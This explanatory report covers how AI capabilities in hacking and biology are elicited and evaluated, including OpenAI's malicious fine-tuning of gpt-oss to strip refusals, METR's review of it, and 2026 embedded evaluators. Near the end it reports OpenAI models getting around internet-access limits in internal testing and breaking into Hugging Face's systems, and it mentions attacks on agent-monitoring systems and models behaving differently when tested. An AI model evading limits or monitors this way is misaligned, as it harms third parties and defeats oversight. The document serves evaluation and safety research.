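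The first contest, AI vs. Humans, lasted 48 hours in March 2025 and had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering, all of which an agent could solve on its own machine. Palisade offered $7,500 in prizes. The second, Cyber Apocalypse, took place a week later and had 62 challenges, which were more varied.

| Agent | Built by | AI vs. Humans: solved | Rank of 403 | Cyber Apocalypse: solved | Rank of 8,129 |
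|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | A security start-up | 19 | 20 | 20 | 859 |
| Claude Code with a hacking prompt | Palisade | 19 | 21 | 5 | 2,496 |
| FCT | A frontier AI developer | 19 | 30 | – | – |
| Imperturbable | An individual | 19 | 33 | – | – |
| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 | 34 | – | – |
| Project S1ngularity | An individual | 14 | 65 | – | – |
| React&Plan | Palisade | 14 | 66 | 2 | 3,199 |
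| Aider | Palisade | – | – | 3 | 2,953 |

The best agent finished in the top 5% of registered teams in the first contest and roughly the top 10% in the second. Many teams that register for such contests never solve a challenge. Among teams that solved at least one, the best agent was in the top 13% in the first contest and the top 21% in the second.

Petrov and Volkov see the first contest as a demonstration of what crowdsourcing can do. Palisade had set the difficulty so that its own React&Plan agent would solve about half the challenges, and four agents solved 19 of the 20. But one of those four was also Palisade's: off-the-shelf Claude Code with a suitable prompt. The others included CAI, whose builders had spent about 500 hours on their scaffold, and Imperturbable, whose builder had spent 17 hours. The challenges were too easy to show which of these agents was best, and Palisade could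 have learned nearly as much by trying a second scaffold of its own.

Cyber Apocalypse is better evidence for inviting outsiders. CAI solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's best agent. Palisade had not designed its scaffold to interact with other machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. Because of that gap, a report based only on Palisade's agents would have put the limit at 5 of 62 challenges. The agents may have used different models as well as different scaffolds, so the contest does not show how much of CAI's lead came from elicitation.

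Using several teams can help for the same reason that making several attempts can. If an easily fixed problem is holding a model's score down and each team has an independent 30% chance of fixing it, the chance that at least one of five teams will fix it is 83%. The benefit shrinks if the teams make the same mistakes, as they might if they all start from the same popular scaffold. Evaluators also need a score that no team can inflate, such as the score in a capture-the-flag contest, where an agent either finds the hidden string or doesn't.

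The $7,500 probably understates what this kind of elicitation costs. Even if CAI had won all of it, its builders would have earned about $15 an hour for their 500 hours. They presumably had other reasons to build the agent, as did the AI developer that took part. The prize also attracted few teams. Palisade invited nine start-ups that specialise in offensive AI, and none accepted. CAI's team approached Palisade uninvited. Five outside teams entered the first contest, and only one of them entered the second. Petrov and Volkov suggest that a little funding for prizes and coordination could add AI tracks to the hundreds of hacking contests already held each year.

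Developers have begun to use such contests too, and Anthropic has entered Claude in several to stress-test its hacking ability. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, November 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the year's hardest events, ahead of 93% of the human teams and just behind the team ranked third in the world. The organisers had written new challenges for the event, so GPT-5 could not have memorised the solutions. The contests differ too much to measure progress since March, but a general-purpose model available by subscription was now competing with elite teams.

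Reassuring test results can go out of date quickly, as work from the research institute RAND shows. RAND asked people to attempt hacking challenges with help from 2025 language models and found no statistically significant benefit. Participants almost never solved the harder challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 solved each of the same challenges in under an hour with little guidance. The models had changed, and agents now acted on their own instead of helping people, so either change could explain the better result.

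### Two scores for the same model on RE-Bench

METR's RE-Bench is a set of seven tasks in machine-learning research engineering, such as making a program run faster on a graphics processor. In early 2025, Anthropic ran a modified version of four of them for the system card of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the report it published with the model. Scores are on a linear scale. If x is the agent's result, a the result of a solution that the agent receives at the start, and b the result of an expert's solution, then

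score = (x − a)/(b − a).

A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 1 means matching the expert. A score of 0.24 therefore means that the agent made about a quarter of the expert's improvement, not that it succeeded in a quarter of its attempts.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.24, which Anthropic described as well below human performance. The previous model, a revised Claude 3.5 Sonnet often called Sonnet 3.6, scored 0.21. But METR had already obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on these four tasks, according to Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025). METR's score for Sonnet 3.6 was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's, about ten times the 0.03 difference Anthropic found between the two models.

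Anthropic said in the card that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's because of differences in internal infrastructure, which it hoped to reduce. It did not mention METR's figure. Stein-Perlman suspects that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but says there may be a good reason for the gap and that Anthropic should have explained it.

Anthropic's staff worked on elicitation by giving the model tools, reading failed runs, and revising the prompts to prevent the same failures. They also tried techniques such as self-reflection and external memory. METR does much the same, but it designed RE-Bench and had more experience with it, which might have helped.

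The number of attempts could also plausibly explain most of the gap. Anthropic reported an average over runs. In its original RE-Bench results, METR let agents divide a fixed amount of time among several runs and counted the best one. Suppose Sonnet 3.6's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The best of five runs would then average 0.50, almost exactly METR's figure, even with identical elicitation. If the standard deviation were only 0.10, METR would have needed the best of more than 400 runs. Anthropic's runs did vary, since it called the difference between its two models "within the noise". Nobody has published a comparison that scores both sets of runs in the same way, which would settle the question.

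Google DeepMind raised a model's score on a test of AI research ability without improving the model, by allowing more attempts. Stein-Perlman writes that the company first reported a score of about 0.15 on the test, its only one for that ability, counting one attempt. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. If these scores were simple chances of success, eight independent attempts would be enough to explain the increase, since 1 − 0.85^8 ≈ 0.73.

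Stein-Perlman argues for counting several attempts, because people using a model in practice can usually try again or pick the best of several outputs. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten tries, reasoning that someone could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. Counting several attempts suits tasks like those in RE-Bench, where the agent can measure how fast its program runs, but it suits a research project less well if each attempt takes a month of computing or if nobody can tell which result is right. For a fair comparison with people, an agent that gets the best of eight tries should face an expert with the same total time. METR's fixed time budget is one way to arrange that.

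A higher RE-Bench score might not have changed Anthropic's decision about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even 0.51 is far below the expert level, and the model solved only 23% of a set of hard software problems, for which Anthropic's threshold was 50%. Elicitation could easily have mattered on another test, removing near-duplicate entries from a file. The model succeeded in 4 of 30 runs, two fewer than it needed to reach Anthropic's threshold of 20%.

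RE-Bench has since lost most of its value for ruling out danger. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which scores each run in METR's published logs as a pass or a fail, reports success rates of 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Opus 4.6. These rates are not on the same scale as the earlier 0.51, but better elicitation can add little when a model nearly always passes.

### Scores without an explanation

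Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that the developers' reports seldom explain why a result means a model is safe. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI said the model was close to being able to help novices create known biological threats but had not reached that point. It did not say what result would have changed this conclusion. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added the missing human scores and found the model ahead of experts on three of the six and roughly level on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

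Better elicitation alone would not solve this problem, because an outsider who doubles the score has not refuted anything if the developer has not said which score would be alarming.

Stein-Perlman describes the examples of poor elicitation as cherry-picked, because the companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. Reed and colleagues were more systematic, checking reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. Two analysts judged most of the tests independently, and the team sent its assessments to the companies for comment. None of the three reports fully described the elicitation. They were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025, so the average report was probably worse.

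Reed and colleagues also found a case where the format of a test hid an improvement. OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model has to pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio had not published its recommendation when OpenAI released its report, so OpenAI's choice of version was hardly negligent.

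One reader of Stein-Perlman's post defended the companies' high thresholds, arguing that tests leave out much of what makes real work hard, such as keeping track of a long project and learning along the way. A model that beats experts on a test may therefore still be of little use to an attacker. On this view, underestimating the score matters less because the score already overstates the danger. The two errors push in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size, so a developer that relies on one to cancel the other needs to estimate both.

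First testers don't always change their method after criticism. Stein-Perlman wrote that Meta's next suite, CyberSecEval 3, listed the lack of written reasoning and tools as a limitation but tested models the same way as before.

### Why good trainers can be weak testers

These cases are mostly compatible with METR's GPT-4 experiment, in which OpenAI's training added much more than METR's elicitation did, because the starting points differ. METR's basic scaffold already let GPT-4 reason and run commands, so only the harder failures were left for its later additions to correct. Meta's prompt allowed neither, so Project Zero could get all the easy gains at once. Outsiders can raise a score much more when the first test was careless than when it was competent.

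Project Zero's results also show how much elicitation depends on the model. In a single attempt, Naptime added 3 points out of 100 to GPT-3.5 Turbo's score and 69 to GPT-4 Turbo's. OpenAI's work on the stronger model made the 69-point gain possible. Neither that work nor Naptime would have produced a perfect score alone, so it makes little sense to ask which contributed more.

METR suggested in its GPT-4 report that a developer's training might leave more room for easy improvement in dangerous abilities than in commercial ones. Incentives may widen that difference, because a higher score on a weapons test may require the developer to add expensive safeguards or delay a release. Even a developer that isn't trying to hide anything has less reason to spend a month improving that score than a score on a software benchmark that helps sell the model.

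Training for products can raise dangerous capabilities as a side effect. Anthropic says that any hacking skill in Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, probably comes from the model's general capabilities rather than from training aimed at hacking. A model can therefore have considerable ability in a dangerous field for which its developer has never built a good scaffold. A specialist outside team like Project Zero is well placed to find that ability.

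The same developer, however, can be thorough on one test and leave obvious gains on another. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials in which people had 12 hours to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, some with a version of the model without safeguards. Participants from an outside company averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it. Few outsiders could have run that trial, because few would get such a version. In the same system card, Anthropic reported results on a set of laboratory-skill questions that the model answered without search or bioinformatics tools, though the threshold was meant for a well-elicited model. But Anthropic had stopped using that test to rule out danger, because the scores were already so high.

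### System cards in 2026

In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman reports that by August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had changed their claims about biology and now said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. They argued that classifiers would block harmful answers and that security would keep extremists from stealing the weights. Poor elicitation weakens that argument less than it weakens a claim that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, but the developer still has to know how strong the safeguards need to be.

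Anthropic's reports have also become more detailed in places. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet card gave only a couple of examples from an internal suite of seven AI research environments. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 card, published in February 2026, covers six such tasks separately, along with six groups of hacking tests and a section on third-party assessments. This is better reporting, but a longer list of tests does not mean that anyone worked harder to get the best score on each.

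Some safety arguments now depend on comparing models. Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 because Sonnet 5 is much less capable at hacking than the company's Mythos 5. Such comparisons can still be valid if mediocre elicitation lowers every model's score equally. Project Zero's results suggest it may not, since Gemini 1.5 Pro looked far weaker than GPT-3.5 Turbo until both had proper tools.

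Outsiders also have more opportunity to challenge the reasoning. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a response to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR doubted the survey evidence because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. These criticisms concern how Anthropic interpreted its evidence and do not show whether its tests elicited the model's full capability.

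The evidence that elicitation itself improved in 2026 is therefore thin. A developer could provide better evidence with little effort by stating, for each danger test, how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use, how long staff spent tuning the set-up and what the model scored with a second scaffold. If each team had stated how it counted its attempts on RE-Bench, readers could tell whether 0.21 and 0.51 conflict.

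## OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss and its outside review

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and cybersecurity. gpt-oss is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and train it further, and OpenAI cannot recall the copies or add safeguards to them later. Its safety margin therefore has to cover any fine-tuning outsiders might do, and OpenAI tried to measure that margin by doing the fine-tuning itself.

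Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a determined attacker would not use the model as released. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and such an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

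### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They assumed this attacker could do a lot of post-training on gpt-oss but could not build a model of the same quality from scratch. OpenAI simulated the attacker using the reinforcement learning software it uses for its own reasoning models.

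Computing cost does not clearly separate these two levels of attacker. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models and the one used in the experiments, took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors. At $3 an hour, that is about $6 million, also a seven-figure sum. Someone starting from scratch would need much more than the final run, including data, experienced staff and money for failed attempts.

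OpenAI wanted to know whether such an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to "High" capability, a danger threshold in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues compared the trained model mainly with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High in biology and cybersecurity. If gpt-oss was no more capable than o3 after this training, it should be below High too, provided OpenAI had judged o3 correctly.

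OpenAI's policy also covers AI research, but Wallace and colleagues did no extra training for it. They considered gpt-oss far below the High capability level in that area. They also thought its elicitation gap was probably small, because its main reinforcement learning had covered many software engineering and research problems.

### Large gains in biology

OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and scores on general tests such as GPQA stayed about the same. OpenAI then trained the model to answer biology questions using a web browser. In early trials, the model trailed experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI added training data for that skill.

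The table compares the fully trained model with human experts and with a version of o3 that did not refuse.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | Trained gpt-oss against experts | Trained gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | Below | About level |
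| ProtocolQA | Explain what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Do the same for procedures that are not online | 36% | Below | Below |

Wallace and colleagues report that gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge, but in OpenAI's model card o3 scored higher. A one-point difference could easily be chance. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, and the trained model's average score was about the same as o3's.

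The training substantially raised scores on many of the biology tests, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and adding the browser. The released model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them, so an outsider who tested only that version would have learned nothing about its knowledge. Much of the gain therefore came from undoing OpenAI's safety training, which an attacker could do for far less than a seven-figure sum.

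Using extra computation at test time to take the most common of several answers did not improve gpt-oss's score on tacit knowledge, though it had helped R1-Zero in mathematics. Voting can only give the right answer if that is already the model's most common one. If the model has learned something false or never learned the fact, adding more votes tends to produce the same mistake.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models to see how much its release would give attackers beyond what they already had. On most of the biology tests, at least one of DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking scored at or near gpt-oss's level. OpenAI did not give those models the same training, so it probably underestimated them and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. Still, judging each release only against existing models can allow a large increase in capability over time. If each of ten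 releases raises the best available score by two points, each increase looks small, but the total is twenty points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well.

### Small gains in cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, giving it a command line, standard hacking tools and a browser that blocked pages with solutions. OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. On those, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original, though the difference was within the margin of error, and 3 points below o3.

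OpenAI also fine-tuned the model on successful runs by a precursor of o3, and had the model propose several actions at each step and choose the best, much as METR had done with GPT-4. Wallace and colleagues report that neither method added more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

Retrying many times would do more. To estimate how much, they fitted the formula

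pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success per attempt and α allows for attempts that fail for the same reason. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones. On this model, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws might be able to afford that, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

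The hardest tests were five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the agent must chain several attack steps. Every model scored 0% on these without hints. Wallace and colleagues report some success with hints, but OpenAI states in the model card that no model solved any scenario even with hints.

A test on which every model scores zero cannot show whether the training helped. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each evaluation. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts still has about a 4% chance of failing all 30. The zeros make a high success rate unlikely, but training could still have raised the rate from 0% to 5%, which would matter to an attacker who can try fifty times.

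Wallace and colleagues attribute the small gain to what the model had already learned. The original gpt-oss never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing also helped little. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of its runs, and it found something helpful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for general agent work, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that more training on hacking added little.

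### What a small gain shows

OpenAI produced the large gain in METR's GPT-4 experiment, but its later work on gpt-oss added almost nothing in cybersecurity. How much a team raises a model's measured capability depends on the work others have already done, as well as on the team's skill and resources.

Suppose a base model solves none of the tasks in a test but could solve 60% of them with perfect elicitation, and each round of work achieves half of the remaining possible gain. If a developer does the first round and an outsider does the second, the developer adds 30 percentage points and the outsider adds 15. The developer's work looks twice as good, though both were equally effective.

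It is tempting to conclude that little capability remains whenever a late round of work adds little. But this is only true if the late round was effective. Let g be the gain from that round and c the share of the available improvement that it captured. The improvement still available is then

g(1 − c)/c.

If a four-point gain captured half of what was available, another four points remain, but if it captured only a tenth, 36 remain. OpenAI's study therefore supports a small safety margin only to the extent that its training came close to the best an attacker could do.

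OpenAI's skill in reinforcement learning and its thorough attempt to remove refusals suggest that c was fairly high, but the study's limitations suggest that it was lower. The 264 hacking challenges are very few compared with the roughly 208,000 questions that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. Wallace and colleagues had good coverage of cryptography but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also describe their scaffolds as basic and cite other work in which agents improved by handing parts of a task to subagents. Project Zero's Naptime and the CAI agent in Palisade's contest show how much a specialised scaffold can improve a model's hacking.

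Some of the failures also look fixable. When an agent misunderstands a time limit or writes a command its tools cannot parse, that may be what METR calls a spurious failure. Gao and colleagues made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B much more reliable by fine-tuning it on stronger agents' sessions. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful runs but did not see a similar improvement. Perhaps gpt-oss had already had more of this kind of training, as OpenAI's explanation implies, or the examples were poorly suited to it.

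In biology, the main gap in OpenAI's worst-case training is that it included no additional pretraining. OpenAI had filtered dangerous documents out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved some of its biology datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced this way. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers might therefore gain little from quickly adding more biology data. But halving ordinary biology data differs from removing the most dangerous documents, and they accept that restoring the filtered documents could raise the score further. Casper and colleagues survey other work in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, so the details of the filtering seem to matter.

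AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) tested filtering in protein models, which are smaller and more specialised than gpt-oss. The filtering worked, but its effect did not necessarily last after fine-tuning. If the same is true of language models, an attacker with the filtered-out data might recover abilities that OpenAI's biology training did not.

The cybersecurity results are decent evidence that a capable team would gain little from a modest amount of extra reinforcement learning on gpt-oss. They are weaker evidence about a team with a much better scaffold or far more data. GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, did well in a hard hacking contest later in 2025. This fits OpenAI's view that general ability was the bottleneck, although GPT-5 and gpt-oss faced different challenges.

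### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise its method before it ran the final experiments. Each received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the method on o4-mini. They could also ask OpenAI's researchers questions. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations.

OpenAI required each recommendation to concern elicitation or additional tests, bear on catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. It marked six of its recommendations as highly urgent.

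| Urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable scores | Fixed a version that had overstated performance and ran all the models again |
| Train on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes |
| Show how scores rise with more computation at test time | Published this for one evaluation, by METR's account |
| State the attacker's computing power, expertise and data | Described its assumed attacker in the paper |
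| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported scores for a version trained not to refuse |
| Give clear criteria for High capability and explain the use of ProtocolQA | Explained what ProtocolQA added but published no criteria |

METR counted the first five as implemented and the last as partly addressed. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR's figures add up to eight. The partly addressed item may account for the difference. OpenAI accepted five of the seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of the six on additional tests. Building a new test can take longer than the 14-day limit.

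ProtocolQA mattered so much because it was the only one of o3's biology tests on which the model had not beaten the expert baseline. An error in it could have changed whether a model appeared to be near the High threshold. The review's correction lowered the scores and made the result more accurate.

OpenAI did not follow all of the reviewers' urgent recommendations. According to its summary of the three reviews, one was to let the model make several attempts on every test and pick the best. OpenAI declined because it had tried similar methods on some tests and expected little gain on the rest. That may well have been right, but it was OpenAI's own estimate of the elicitation gap, which the reviewers had been brought in to question.

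OpenAI first said that it decides whether a model is High through a holistic process. When METR raised the question of thresholds again after the paper came out, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not tell METR what they were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them. METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds that stay the same from one model to the next. As a compromise, it suggests that developers could update their thresholds regularly if they show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests.

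Under its nondisclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish. A passage about the thresholds in METR's account originally mentioned differences between the draft and the published paper. OpenAI asked METR to delete the mention because OpenAI considers the contents of drafts confidential. METR did so, and states that the approval process did not change its conclusions. METR disclosed the deletion, but readers still cannot see how OpenAI's account changed on the one urgent item that METR considered unresolved.

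The timing also limited the review's value to the public. METR published its report in October 2025, eleven weeks after OpenAI released the weights. METR's private advice could improve the experiments, but any warning in its public report would have come too late to keep the model from spreading.

### What a reviewer can establish without running tests

One advantage of this arrangement is that METR didn't need its own computing power, data or training software, because it could get OpenAI to use OpenAI's in new ways. For example, when METR asked for training data closer to ProtocolQA, OpenAI could add it.

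A reviewer can tell from a study's design whether a test allows tools, whether the training data match the skill in question, and whether the assumed attacker has realistic resources. They can also judge whether a conclusion follows from the results. For example, anyone reading Meta's prompt for CyberSecEval 2 could have noticed how restrictive it was, but Project Zero had to run the tests to discover how much the restrictions had lowered the scores.

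METR could not establish that OpenAI's training had come close to the model's limit. The transcripts it initially received came from o4-mini, and it relied on OpenAI's account and the published paper to judge how OpenAI had followed its advice. Those sources might not have revealed a mistake in the final runs, such as a poorly chosen training setting. Without a threshold, METR also could not say whether even an accurate score was low enough. OpenAI had asked it to judge only whether the reasons for a threshold were clear, not whether they were sound.

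The review also did not cover OpenAI's choice of attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. An attacker with little money could start from those weights, but OpenAI's assumptions exclude this scenario. A review of the method would not reveal how capable such a model might be.

SecureBio ran the maliciously trained model itself, so its tests covered part of what METR's review could not. OpenAI's model card lists outside tests only for biology, so the finding that cybersecurity training added little depends on OpenAI's own runs. Even in biology, SecureBio tested a version that OpenAI had trained, so it could not check how capable a better-trained version would have been.

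SecureBio's more recent *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), on a closed OpenAI model, shows what an outsider can learn by running tests. SecureBio had access to several configurations, including one without any biological safeguards. With the separate safety filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, unlike earlier models. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. A review of the written method would probably have missed the problem, because it lay in how that version behaved. SecureBio sent preliminary findings four days after getting access and delivered its final report four days before the public release.

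Evaluators learn different things from running tests and reviewing methods, so ideally they do both. Outsiders who work inside a company, as some did in 2026, have a better chance of doing so.

### Open-weight releases after gpt-oss

Tests like OpenAI's did not quickly become standard practice. Casper and colleagues examined reports on the most-downloaded 2025 language model from each of ten organisations, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google and NVIDIA. Only OpenAI reported testing its model against tampering. They knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release, though they note that a developer may have run such tests without publishing them. Their survey, published in March 2026, covers only models released up to October 2025.

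The AI company Thinking Machines released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes robust safety testing and argues for releasing models in stages while society's defences improve. Safety testing can mean anything from counting refusals to a full attempt at malicious training, so a commitment to it does not by itself show that Inkling's assessment was as rigorous as OpenAI's study.

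Among outside evaluators, AISI came closest to OpenAI's worst-case training with its October 2026 work on protein models, which examined whether a safeguard would survive fine-tuning. An outsider can run this kind of test on any open-weight model it can afford to train. Unlike OpenAI, however, an evaluator that starts after the release can no longer influence whether the weights become public. To do so, it would need the weights in advance or a developer willing to do the training for it.

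## Outside evaluators inside the companies in 2026

METR reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments from outside the company, using material that OpenAI sent. In 2026, AI companies began letting outside evaluators use their internal systems and question their staff. This access let evaluators check some claims they had previously taken on trust.

### What evaluators had to take on trust

In its 2025 reports on OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could measure how the models did in its own tests, but it relied partly on OpenAI's assertions to conclude that other elicitation methods would not get much more out of them. For GPT-5, METR used an "assurance checklist" covering matters it could not verify itself. METR's Lucas Sato later said in an online discussion that METR had redacted some details and the specific language of the checklist from its public report, along with some longer extracts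 of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report it gave OpenAI on 1 August. He said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions.

The exact wording would still have helped readers. A developer that says it spent a month looking for a better elicitation method and found none can justify a much smaller safety margin than one that says only that it knows of none.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Many risks depend on the company's controls as much as on the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo wants to do embedded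 work itself, so it has an interest in this argument. But the first reason is hard to dispute when a company uses a model for AI research, because the model can speed up the company's work before anyone outside knows it exists.

Outside evaluators' access widened in steps. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report with METR for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A few months later, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

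Outside evaluators still need to run independent tests even when they can read a developer's full report. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and said that with only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because its own tests indicated that the model could not do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in one of them.

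### The first assessments on the inside

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a METR pilot in March 2026 as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

The next assessment followed an incident in which OpenAI's models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that they had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and the agents were often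 unreliable.

| Work | Outsiders | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking Anthropic's agent monitoring (March 2026) | METR | 1 person for 3 weeks |
| Investigating the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI (July and August) | METR and Redwood | 6 days on site |
| Estimating how fast research is accelerating at Anthropic (August to October) | METR | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks |
| Attacking OpenAI's agent monitoring (published in October) | METR and Redwood | 2 people for 3 weeks |
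| Assessing risks at Anthropic (announced in October) | METR | 6 people |
| Looking for signs that OpenAI's models subvert their developer (announced in November) | Apollo Research | 6 people for 4 months |

The first pilot took three person-weeks, METR's work on acceleration about 28, and Apollo's project should take about 100.

### The autumn agreements

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised outsiders employee-like access too. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the Accord as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That is a weaker promise than Amodei's or Altman's, because an auditor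 can do a lot of work without an employee's access.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work on company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it cannot veto publication.

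Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will evaluate and attack models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays Accenture for the work but says that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

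On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the interpretability company Goodfire and the non-profit evaluator Transluce. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's part. Apollo's team will examine models during training, evaluation and internal use, under "scoped rules of access". OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

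Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that the agreements fulfil the White House Accord, as OpenAI claimed. They could do so and still fall short of Altman's promise, because he had promised more than the Accord calls for.

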